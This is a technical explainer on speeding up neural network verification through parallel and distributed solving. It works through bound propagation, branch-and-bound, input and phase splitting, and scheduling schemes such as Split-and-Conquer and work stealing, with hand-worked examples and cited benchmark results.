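# Parallel, distributed and incremental solving of neural network verification queries

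## What a verification query is and how a solver searches it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For example, an image classifier should keep its answer when the pixels of a photograph get slightly lighter or darker, and there are far too many such variations to test one at a time. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives other properties that are precise enough to prove: a loan decision does not change with the applicant's gender, or a small network picks the same class as the larger one it replaces. "This picture shows a dog" is a poor candidate because it is hard to write as a formula.

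Verifiers, or solvers, are programs that search for these proofs, and their main problem is time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 problems for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, and those runs alone took about 35 days of computing. On the worst of the six classifiers, 14.33% of runs ended without an answer.

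### Networks, queries and answers

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple nonlinear function. In ReLU networks, which most of this research studies, the function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is therefore in one of two phases. It is active when z is positive, and outputs z, or inactive when z is negative, and outputs zero. At z = 0 both phases give the same output, so a solver can pick either. Everything else in the network is linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly, so the difficulty comes from not knowing which phase each neuron is in.

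A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden output condition. The solver determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if such an input, called a counterexample, exists, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) otherwise. To prove a property, one uses its negation as the forbidden condition and shows that the query is UNSAT.

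*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) calls a verifier sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time for every network. An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown". Finite time can be very long, so in practice even a complete verifier runs under a time limit and sometimes reaches it.

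Here is a query small enough to work by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. There are two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = h1 + h2. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5, so outputs with y > 2.5 are forbidden. The property is true because y never exceeds 2, but a solver has to establish that.

### Bounding the output

Bound propagation means computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value over the whole input region, one layer after another. Interval arithmetic is the crudest way to do it. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit of 4 is far too loose because h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, while h2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, and interval arithmetic does not keep track of which inputs produce each limit.

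Linear bounds do keep that information. Suppose the sum z entering a neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The neuron is then unstable: the bounds known so far do not settle its phase. Drawn on a graph, ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The straight line joining the two ends lies above this bent line everywhere in between, which gives the usual upper bound

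ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that this is tighter than the flat limit u used in the earlier solver Reluplex. In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding the two makes x2 cancel, and y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. That beats 4 but is still above 2.5. The bound is inconclusive: it proves nothing, and it comes with no counterexample either. (A full tool also needs lower lines, for neurons that enter a later sum with a negative weight. This network has none.)

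The slack appears at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where both sums equal 1 and each neuron outputs 1, but the straight line allows 1.5. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this gap the relaxation error. Only unstable neurons have it. If x1 ran from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, neither sum could go negative, both neurons would always be active, and y would equal 2·x1 exactly. The first bound would then be 2, which would complete the proof. So a query that is hard over a large input region can be easy over a smaller one on the same network. Bunel and colleagues likewise observed on convolutional networks that difficulty depends on how far the inputs may move as well as on network size.

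### Splitting and the search tree

When the bound is inconclusive, a complete verifier usually turns to branch-and-bound. It splits the query into sub-queries, each of which is the original query with extra constraints. It then bounds each sub-query and splits again any that remain undecided. The sub-queries together cover the whole query, so the original is SAT if and only if at least one sub-query is SAT (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026).

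Take a split on h1. On the inactive side x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0, so y is just h2, which is at most 2. That part is proved. On the active side x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, with no relaxation error. But h2 is as unstable as before, and the bound becomes

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. On this side the split has so far bought nothing. A further split on h2 finishes the job. With h2 inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. With h2 active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Every part is now UNSAT, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds.

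| Node | Fixed phases | Upper bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | none | 3 | open, split on h1 |
| 2 | h1 inactive | 2 | proved |
| 3 | h1 active | 3 | open, split on h2 |
| 4 | h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | proved |
| 5 | h1 active, h2 active | 2 | proved |

This record of splits is the search tree. It has five nodes and three leaves, the leaves being the sub-queries that the solver settled. It is also lopsided: one side of the root ends immediately and the other holds three of the five nodes. (A tree of two-way splits with L leaves always has 2L − 1 nodes, so the number of leaves fixes the number of bounding steps.)

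A real solver does the same thing with a list of open sub-queries. It takes one off the list and bounds it. If the bound rules out every forbidden output, the solver closes the sub-query. If it finds a concrete input that violates the property, the search stops with SAT. Otherwise, the solver splits the sub-query and puts the parts back on the list. An empty list means UNSAT. Bunel and colleagues point out that the designer must choose which open sub-query to take next, how to split it, and how to compute the bounds.

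A solver can also split on an input instead of a neuron, by halving the input's range. In the example, halving the range of x2 at zero gives a bound of about 2.67 on both sides, so neither half closes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses neuron splits because they work better for networks with many inputs.

Bunel and colleagues computed bounds by solving linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, but found that this step became a bottleneck on larger networks. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead built a complete verifier from fast incomplete ones that run massively in parallel. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 again took this approach, combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound.

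Some queries can be solved without a tree. If the property in the example were y ≤ 1.5, a solver could try x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a point where the root bound is at its highest, get y = 2, and answer SAT without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, works roughly this way. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, and never splits. On the 3,373 queries of the main track, it gave 1,007 SAT answers and 544 UNSAT answers, while α,β-CROWN gave 1,182 and 1,982. The comparison is a little unfair, since the organisers counted SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24, and α,β-CROWN also computes tighter bounds. Still, SuperSimple came much closer to α,β-CROWN on counterexamples than on proofs, which suggests that most of the hard searching is on UNSAT queries.

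### How large the tree can get

A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2^N combinations of phases, and in the worst case the search needs a leaf for each one (*Learning to Split*, 2025). The search always ends, because once a solver has fixed every phase, the network is a single linear formula (plus a constant), which is easy to check. The example has four combinations but needed only three leaves, because the bound at node 2 closed two combinations together. Fifty unstable neurons allow more than 10^15 combinations, so a solver needs good bounds to avoid visiting most of them.

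No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Deciding whether a query on a ReLU network is SAT is NP-complete, which means that a correct SAT answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast general method would also give fast methods for many other problems that have so far resisted them. The result is usually attributed to *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz and colleagues introduced the solver of that name and ran it on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found gaps in the proof. The original proof used the violating input as the certificate without showing that one can always write such an input in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phase of every neuron as the certificate. Fixing these phases leaves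 a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A solver faces the same kind of problem at a leaf where it has fixed every phase.

It follows from their argument that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed cap. Restricting the shape of the network does not help in the same way. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, which can be very deep. These results concern the worst case, and about 95% of the 60,000 runs on the six classifiers finished within their 1,000-second limit. The worst case still matters for parallel solving, because one more unstable neuron can double the search tree, while doubling the number of processors at best roughly halves the time.

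### Measuring the time saved

A worker is one core, machine or graphics processor that solves sub-queries. Suppose that bounding any node of the example takes one second. A single worker then needs five seconds. Two workers that share the tree, each taking an open sub-query whenever there is one, need three seconds. In the first second, one worker bounds the root while the other is idle. They then bound nodes 2 and 3 in parallel, followed by nodes 4 and 5.

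Wall-clock time is the elapsed time until the answer, here three seconds. CPU time is the processing time summed over all workers, here still five seconds. Speedup is the old wall-clock time divided by the new one, 5/3 or about 1.67. Efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of workers, about 0.83. An efficiency of 1 would mean two workers finished in half the time. A third worker would not shorten the wall-clock time in this example, because there are never more than two open nodes at once, so efficiency would drop to 0.56.

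CPU time can change without changing wall-clock time. Suppose we split the query on h1 before solving starts and give each of the two workers one side. The worker with the inactive side finishes after one second and then sits idle, while the other takes three seconds. CPU time falls to four seconds because neither worker bounds the root, but wall-clock time is still three seconds. Anyone renting the machines pays for six worker-seconds with or without the initial split.

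*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why an even split matters. One split of a query gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both splits use 310 seconds of CPU time, but with two workers the uneven split takes 300 seconds of wall-clock time and the even one takes 160. These are speedups of 1.03 and 1.94 over one worker solving both parts in turn.

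An UNSAT query finishes only when its slowest part does, because every part needs a proof. A SAT query can end as soon as any worker finds a counterexample, so its speedup depends partly on luck. A run that hits its time limit has no finishing time, so its speedup can't be calculated. Benchmark scores such as PAR-2 therefore count it as taking twice the limit.

### Three ways to save time

Separate workers can solve the parts of one hard query at the same time, because the sub-queries do not depend on one another. With many varied queries, it may help more to give each one to a solver that suits it. Even the winner of the 2026 competition was not the best tool on every main-track benchmark, since the best tool on each gets 100 points and the winner scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400. With many similar queries, a solver can avoid repeating work by reusing what it did earlier. *Incremental Neural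 Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. This takes a series of queries on the same network with slightly different input regions, and existing verifiers typically start each one from scratch.

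## Cutting one query into parts

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, have long split hard problems into parts. In 2011 Heule and colleagues introduced one such method, cube-and-conquer. It chooses a few variables by lookahead, which means trying out candidates and measuring their effect, and splits the problem on them. Each resulting combination of fixed values is called a cube, and separate solvers work on the cubes in parallel. Wu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

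A network query can be split either by the ranges of its inputs or by the phases of its neurons. As in the search tree, the partition must be exhaustive, meaning that the parts cover the whole query, so that no counterexample can fall outside them. Wu and colleagues state that the whole procedure is sound and complete if the partition is exhaustive and the solver used on the parts is sound and complete.

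It is easy to make the parts cover the whole query. An input lies either below or above the midpoint of its range, and the sum entering a neuron is either at most zero or at least zero. Parts may share a boundary or overlap, though this repeats a little work. A gap is far more serious, because a solver would miss a counterexample inside it and report a false proof.

### Cutting by input ranges

Take the two-neuron example again, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the property y ≤ 2.5. Halve the range of x1 at zero. When x1 lies between −1 and 0, both sums lie between −2 and 1, and the straight-line bound on each neuron is a third of its sum plus 2/3. Adding the two makes x2 cancel:

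y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.

That part is proved. When x1 lies between 0 and 1, both sums lie between −1 and 2, and the same steps give y ≤ (4·x1 + 4)/3, which reaches 8/3, or about 2.67. This part stays open, so halve x2 there. With x2 between 0 and 1, h1 is always active and equals x1 + x2, while the sum entering h2 lies between −1 and 1. Hence

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

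By symmetry the other half also gives 2.5, and the proof is complete.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Upper bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 4/3 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 8/3 | open, halve x2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2.5 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.5 | proved |

The search again ends with three leaves, as it did with phase splits, but the bound of 2.5 is exactly at the limit. Bisection would never finish if the property were y ≤ 2, which is also true. A square with sides of length s in the corner where x1 and x2 both equal 1 gives the bound 2 + s/2. Repeated halving lowers this bound to 2.25, then 2.125, and so on, but never to 2. Phase splits prove y ≤ 2 with the same three leaves as before.

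The solver used on the parts needs to be complete. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, proves that cutting every input range into N equal pieces shrinks the error in the output bounds at least in proportion to 1/N. With enough pieces, the bounds therefore get close enough to the true range to prove any property that holds with a margin. Marabou does not need that margin, because it gives each part to a complete solver that can still split on neurons.

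ReluVal was also an early parallel verifier. Each thread took a piece of the input region, since the pieces don't depend on one another. The bisection tree was often lopsided, so a few threads kept refining while most were idle. The developers therefore added a routine that moves work from the deep branches to idle threads. Cutting by inputs also makes the parts easy to interpret. In one collision-avoidance query, only the distance to the other aircraft varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal found that distances up to about 6,402 were free of counterexamples and that the violations were at greater distances.

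Splitting input ranges works poorly when there are many inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 784 pixels of a small image gives about 10^236, which is far too many to solve. Making only eight parts, one for each of eight workers, takes three successive halvings, which leaves at least 781 pixels with their full range in each part. Few neurons become stable as a result, so each part is nearly as hard as the original query.

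### Cutting by neuron phases

A phase split directly addresses the source of the difficulty because it removes the chosen neuron's relaxation error in both parts, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

The ReluVal group soon moved to this approach. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented Neurify, which splits first on the unstable neurons with the largest estimated effect on the output. It passes each part to a linear programming solver, and a pool of threads solves the parts in parallel. Some neurons lead to much more work than others, so Neurify periodically evens out the threads' queues.

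Neurify also had tighter bounds than ReluVal, so comparing the two programs directly would not isolate the effect of splitting. Wang and colleagues therefore gave ReluVal the new bounds but kept its input bisection. On three networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images and a limit of 600 seconds, Neurify still verified up to 65% more cases than this modified ReluVal. Input bisection usually timed out once pixel values were allowed to vary widely.

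*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier results that also favour phase splits on larger networks, in this case convolutional networks of around a thousand neurons. The paper notes one drawback: there are many more neurons than inputs to choose from, so the choice has to be quick to compute.

### Choosing where to cut

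*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the ideal split as the one that minimises total bounding time, which the number of sub-queries approximates well. This criterion is enough on a single core, but with several workers the parts should also take similar amounts of time. With two workers, parts of 150 and 160 seconds finish in 160 seconds, while parts of 10 and 300 seconds take 300, although the total is the same.

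Wu and colleagues found that after a split, one part, and sometimes both, often took about as long to solve as the original query, or longer. A partition made of such splits keeps every worker busy but saves no time.

**Inputs.** The simplest rule is to halve the widest input. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) started with this rule, then replaced it with BaBSB, which roughly estimates how much halving each input would improve the output bound and picks the input with the largest improvement. In the example, the ranges of x1 and x2 both have length 2, so width can't decide between them. But halving x1 closes one part immediately, while halving x2 leaves both parts open at 2.67.

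An early version of Marabou instead ran the network on many sampled points to see which input variable mattered most. Wu and colleagues report that sampling took a lot of computation, and that both sampling and the widest-input rule did reasonably well on networks with few inputs.

ReluVal scores each input by multiplying its width by the largest possible size of the output's gradient with respect to that input. In the example, raising x1 raises the active sums, so the gradient for x1 lies between 0 and 2. For x2, the two neurons have opposite effects, so the gradient lies between −1 and 1. The scores are 2 × 2 = 4 for x1 and 1 × 2 = 2 for x2, so the rule correctly picks x1. The rule cut ReluVal's running time by up to 96% compared with taking the inputs in a fixed order.

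The gradient can also make the split unnecessary. Since y never falls as x1 rises, it reaches its maximum at x1 = 1. There both neurons are active for every x2, and y is exactly 2. ReluVal also includes this check, with a smaller average saving of about 17%.

**Neurons.** Wu and colleagues choose neurons by a quantity they call polarity. If the sum entering a neuron lies between a and b, with a below zero and b above it, its polarity is

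p = (a + b)/(b − a).

Polarity ranges from −1 to 1. A neuron with bounds −1 and 9 has polarity 0.8. The active part keeps nine tenths of the range, so the new constraint excludes little. The inactive part keeps only the range from −1 to 0 and sets the output to zero, which tightens the bounds on later neurons considerably. The inactive part is then probably easy to solve, and the active part nearly as hard as the original query. A neuron with bounds −5 and 5 has polarity 0, and each part gets half the range.

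Marabou picks the neuron with polarity closest to zero among the first 5% of unstable neurons, counting from the input side. Early neurons feed more of the network, so fixing them tightens more bounds.

Polarity takes little compute because it depends only on a neuron's own bounds, but for the same reason it can be misleading. Both neurons in the example have polarity zero, yet the split on h1 was uneven, with one part closing at once and the other keeping the root's bound of 3.

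Another rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron by a rough estimate of how much splitting it would improve the output bound (described briefly in *When to Trust AI* (2023)). *Learning to Split* compared several rules in Marabou on 170 queries about ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using one core and a one-hour limit. Polarity solved 143 queries, BaBSR solved 145, and a rule trained by reinforcement learning solved 147. Pseudo-impact, which scores each neuron by the effect that splitting it had earlier, solved 107. All four runs used pseudo-impact for the first three splits, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the rules perform at the top of the tree, where a parallel partition makes its cuts.

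Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested the top of the tree directly. Their version for Marabou uses polarity to pick ten candidates, tries each one two levels deep, and counts how many other neurons become stable on each side. If a split stabilises a neurons in one part and b in the other (plain counts here, no longer bounds), its score is

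ab/(a + b + 1).

The score is higher for balanced splits. A split that stabilises 9 neurons in one branch and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises 5 in each scores about 2.3, although the total is the same. Marabou uses this score for the top five levels of the search tree, then returns to a rule that takes less computation.

With BaBSR as the base rule, lookahead raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark. On four MNIST networks, the change ranged from three fewer solved queries to eleven more, depending on the network and the base rule. The overhead is large on easy queries. Lookahead slowed one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, but it cut the time for a hard query from 538 seconds to 66. α,β-CROWN already used a one-level lookahead, and Davis and colleagues measured average speedups of 15% to 24% from looking two levels ahead on the UNSAT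 queries that needed branch-and-bound.

These experiments measured the search itself, without distributing the parts across separate machines. But a parallel run distributes the parts created by the first few splits, so every worker's load depends on them. Spending a few seconds choosing these splits adds little to a query expected to take an hour.

### Testing phases before cutting

Some neurons are poor choices for splitting a query, whichever rule selects them. Wu and colleagues use these neurons in a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. For each unstable neuron, the solver temporarily assumes the phase with the smaller range and tries to solve the query under a short time limit, two seconds in their main experiment. If the answer is UNSAT, no counterexample has the neuron in that phase, so the solver permanently fixes the other phase. If the test times out, the solver leaves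 the neuron unfixed and moves on. Each newly fixed phase can make the remaining tests easier, so the solver repeats the pass until no more neurons are fixed.

This method alone solves the two-neuron example. If h1 is inactive, y is at most 2, so the test is UNSAT and h1 must be active. With h1 active, if h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2 is at most 2, so h2 must be active as well. With both active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and no neuron is left to split.

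A phase fixed in this way is specific to the query. If a neuron is fixed as active, any counterexample must make it active, but other inputs in the region may not. Keeping the fixed phases after changing the forbidden outputs may therefore produce a false proof.

The tests are independent, so they run well in parallel. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and if every test ran to its limit, one pass would use 600 seconds of CPU time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. In a separate trial on 120 queries with 32 cores, Wu and colleagues varied the time limit per neuron. With longer limits, the tests fixed more neurons, but above eight seconds the extra preprocessing took more time than it saved.

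### Eight cores against one

Wu and colleagues compared the two partitions on 680 queries, each limited to one hour of wall-clock time. Of these, 180 were on 45 ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each. Another 200 were on the two TinyTaxiNet networks, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels. The other 300 were on three MNIST networks with 784 inputs and between 100 and 400 neurons. The baseline was Marabou on one core. The parallel versions used eight cores, started by cutting the query into eight parts, and cut any part that exceeded its time budget into four more.

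The table gives the number of queries solved. "Mixed" means input splits on ACAS Xu and phase splits on the image networks. Wu and colleagues calculated the plain mixed row from the two rows above it. The direction rule also uses polarity, so the solver first explores the phase with the wider range, where a counterexample is more likely.

| Configuration | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | All (680) |
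|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Eight cores, input splits | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Eight cores, phase splits | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Eight cores, mixed | 175 | 181 | 203 | 559 |
| Mixed + direction rule | 176 | 181 | 209 | 566 |
| Mixed + iterative propagation | 175 | 183 | 204 | 562 |
| Mixed + both | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify, eight cores | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

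One core solved 326 of the 500 image queries. Eight cores solved 384 with phase splits but only 241 with input splits, fewer than one core solved alone.

The loss was entirely in proofs, with UNSAT answers falling from 281 on the single core to 188 with input splits. Input splits found slightly more counterexamples, 53 against 45, because a counterexample in any one part settles the query. The time budget is the likely reason for the decline in proofs. When a worker ran out of time on a part, its work was lost and the part was replaced with four that were hardly easier. If the parts were simply about as hard as the whole query, that would explain only a lack of improvement, since eight workers should then take roughly as long as one.

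Totals like these can't be used to calculate a speedup, because each configuration solved a different set of queries. But on two of the four ACAS Xu properties, every version of Marabou solved all 45 queries, so the times are comparable. For the 42 UNSAT queries of one property, one core took 6,689 seconds in total, eight cores with input splits took 1,468, and eight with phase splits took 2,205. These are speedups of 4.6 and 3.0, or efficiencies of 0.57 and 0.38. On the other property, phase splits gave a slightly larger speedup than input splits, 4.0 against 3.7. Wu and colleagues had tuned the parallel settings on a small subset of the benchmarks, which may slightly overstate the speedups.

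Iterative propagation helped mainly on hard queries. The configuration with both iterative propagation and the direction rule was behind the one with only the direction rule until about 500 seconds, then overtook it. On three very easy SAT queries, preprocessing raised the total time from 10 seconds to 91.

### Which partition to use

The figures in the table are out of date because they rest on the Reluplex search procedure, which Marabou has since replaced. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) compared the newer solver with an early version on 745 queries, one core each, and found it at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. A faster solver changes which queries are worth cutting up. On graphics processors, De Palma and colleagues instead compute bounds for hundreds of sub-queries together on one device.

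The finding about input dimension has held up better. Marabou 2.0 still supports both kinds of split, and by default it uses input splits for ten or fewer inputs and phase splits above that. This is a sensible rule for anyone without evidence of their own. The exact threshold is less certain, because the 2020 experiment used networks with five inputs and networks with 128 or more, and nothing in between. Phase splits are the safer choice in doubtful cases. They solved five fewer of the 180 ACAS Xu queries than input splits did, while input splits solved 143 fewer of the 500 image network queries than phase splits did. It also makes sense to count only the inputs that vary in the query, since an image query in which three pixels can change has only three ranges to halve.

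Running bound propagation on the new parts and comparing them with their parent usually reveals a bad split before much time is lost. If the output bounds have hardly moved and about as many neurons are unstable as before, the workers will solve nearly the same query several times. If one part closes at once and the other looks like the parent, a second worker will soon be idle. But it helps to look two levels down before rejecting a split. In the example, the active side of h1 had the same bound as the root, and the next split closed both of its parts.

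The more reliable check is to solve a sample of queries uncut on one core, then solve the same queries in parts and compare the running times, recording the time of every part. An increase in total CPU time is acceptable if the slowest part takes much less time than the uncut query. If it takes about as long, more workers won't help an UNSAT query, and the remedy is a different split.

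## Scheduling the parts over cores and machines

Nobody knows in advance how long each part of a query will take. Suppose four workers get one part each, and the parts need 2, 3, 4 and 40 seconds. Three workers finish within four seconds and then sit idle until the fourth finishes, so the query takes 40 seconds of wall-clock time. One worker solving the parts in turn would need 49 seconds, so four workers give a speedup of only 1.2 and an efficiency of 0.31.

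No schedule can finish in less time than the total work divided by the number of workers, here 49/4 or about 12 seconds. Making more parts than workers helps with small differences in solving time, because a worker that finishes an easy part can take another. It does not help with a part that takes 40 seconds, which the scheduler has to detect during the run and split again.

### Split-and-Conquer

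Wu and colleagues use a time limit to find the hard parts. Their procedure, Split-and-Conquer, keeps a queue in which each entry is a sub-query with its own limit. It has four settings: the initial number of parts N0, the first time limit T0, the number of new parts N made after a timeout, and the factor F by which the limit then grows. It runs as follows:

1. Cut the query into N0 parts and put each one in the queue with the limit T0.
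2. Whenever a worker is free, it takes the entry at the front and runs the solver on it, up to the limit.
3. If the solver answers SAT, the whole query is SAT and the run stops.
4. If the solver answers UNSAT, that part is finished.
5. If time runs out, the worker cuts the part into N new ones and puts them at the back of the queue, with a limit F times as long.
6. When no parts remain, the query is UNSAT.

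With several workers, the solver can conclude that the query is UNSAT only when the queue is empty and every worker has finished. Until then, a part that a worker is still solving may time out, which adds N more parts to the queue.

With the same four parts, N = 4 and a first limit of 5 seconds that doubles after a timeout, the three easy parts finish after 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The hard one times out at 5 seconds, and its worker splits it into four. All four workers are now free, so if each new part needs 9 seconds, which is within the new limit of 10, they finish together at 14 seconds. The speedup is 3.5. CPU time is 50 seconds, including 5 spent on the call that timed out.

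The result depends on the settings. With a factor of 1.5, the second limit is 7.5 seconds, and all four new parts time out just before they would have finished. If each then splits into four parts of 2.25 seconds, the run takes 21.5 seconds.

| Schedule | Wall-clock time (s) | CPU time (s) | CPU time lost to timeouts (s) | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 49 | 49 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
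| Four workers, fixed parts | 40 | 49 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Four workers, limit doubles | 14 | 50 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Four workers, limit grows by 1.5 | 21.5 | 80 | 35 | 2.3 | 0.57 |

A bad split slows solving far more than a slightly short time limit. Suppose splitting the hard part never makes it easier, so every new part also needs 40 seconds. With doubling limits, the four new parts time out 15 seconds after the start, and the 16 after them at 95 seconds. The next 64 get a limit of 40 seconds and finish at 735 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the fixed partition. Something similar but less extreme probably happened with input splits on the image networks, where eight cores solved fewer queries than one.

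In the eight-core experiments, where N0 was 8 and N was 4, Wu and colleagues set F to 1.5. The first limit was 10% of the network's size in seconds, or 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network if size means its 300 neurons. For a cloud version with p workers they used a first limit of 5 seconds, kept F at 1.5, and let N grow slowly with the number of workers:

N = 2^⌊(5 + log2 p)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 4 new parts with 4 workers, 8 with 16, and 16 with 1,000. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, ran Marabou with 12 workers, a first limit of 5 seconds and a factor of 1.5, and gave the value 4 to both options that control splitting. Before copying such values, check whether an option counts parts or successive halvings, since four halvings make 16 parts.

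A short first time limit, a small factor or a large N makes the procedure split more often. An infinite first time limit reduces the procedure to a fixed partition. The factor should be above 1, because otherwise the procedure could time out repeatedly on a part that splitting does not make easier.

### How many calls time out

A solver call that times out shows only that its part is hard. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than 1/N of the solver calls on an UNSAT query time out.

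The proof only requires counting. Let t be the number of calls that time out. Each call works either on one of the N0 initial parts or on one of the N parts made after a timeout. An UNSAT run ends only when the workers have tried every part, so there are N0 + N·t calls altogether. The fraction that time out is

t/(N0 + N·t) < 1/N,

because N0 is greater than zero.

Wu and colleagues state the theorem for N no larger than N0. They need that condition because their proof also counts the original query as a call that timed out, although no worker runs it. The condition is unnecessary if we count only the calls that workers run. The argument does not apply to SAT queries, because a counterexample can end the run while many parts are still in the queue. Timeouts may then be a larger share of the calls made.

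The theorem bounds the number of wasted calls, not the wasted time. In the example with doubling limits, 1 call in 8 timed out, and it used 10% of the CPU time. With the factor of 1.5, 5 calls in 24 timed out. That is 21%, below the bound of 25%, but those five calls used 44% of the CPU time. A call that times out always uses its full limit, while the others may finish early. If the final parts were all trivial, nearly all the CPU time could be wasted. The time spent on timed-out calls is therefore worth recording separately. If it is a large share of the total and the new parts finish soon after being cut, the first limit is probably too long. If the new parts mostly time out as well, the limit is too short or the splits are bad.

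### Central queues and work stealing

Split-and-Conquer has one central queue. This design is simple and works with almost any complete solver, because the scheduler only has to start the solver and stop it at the time limit. Marabou 2.0 still works this way. Its multi-thread manager starts several copies of the solving engine and, according to Wu and colleagues, partitions the query, then does so again during the run to give idle workers independent sub-queries. The manager can instead run the whole query several times with different random seeds.

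With the central queue, timed-out work is lost, and workers can delay each other if they access the queue too often. These delays hardly matter when a call takes seconds or minutes, but they matter a great deal when a task takes a fraction of a millisecond.

Work stealing avoids both. Each worker keeps its own list of open sub-queries, and an idle worker takes some that a busy worker has not started, so no work is lost. However, the scheduler needs access to the solver's internal list, which usually means changing the solver.

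Bak and colleagues built a version of this into their verifier, nnenum. Its exact mode pushes a whole set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time, rather than bounding a query and splitting it when the bound is inconclusive. At each unstable neuron, nnenum cuts the set in two, one piece for each phase. When a piece reaches the output, nnenum checks whether it contains a forbidden output. A task is therefore a set together with the layer and neuron it has reached, and any thread can continue processing it from that point.

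Each nnenum thread has a local collection of these tasks. The threads periodically share how many tasks they have, and if one has run out, the others push some of theirs to a shared queue. Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, although the busy threads initiate the transfer.

Bak and colleagues tested the scheme on an ACAS Xu query on which every tool in an earlier evaluation had run out of time or memory. One thread on a laptop took 655 seconds and followed 484,555 sets to the output. A cloud server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds. The extra cores account for only part of that difference, because the server was also the faster machine. On each machine, doubling the number of cores used roughly halved the time, up to the number of physical cores. Running two threads per core reduced the time comparatively little.

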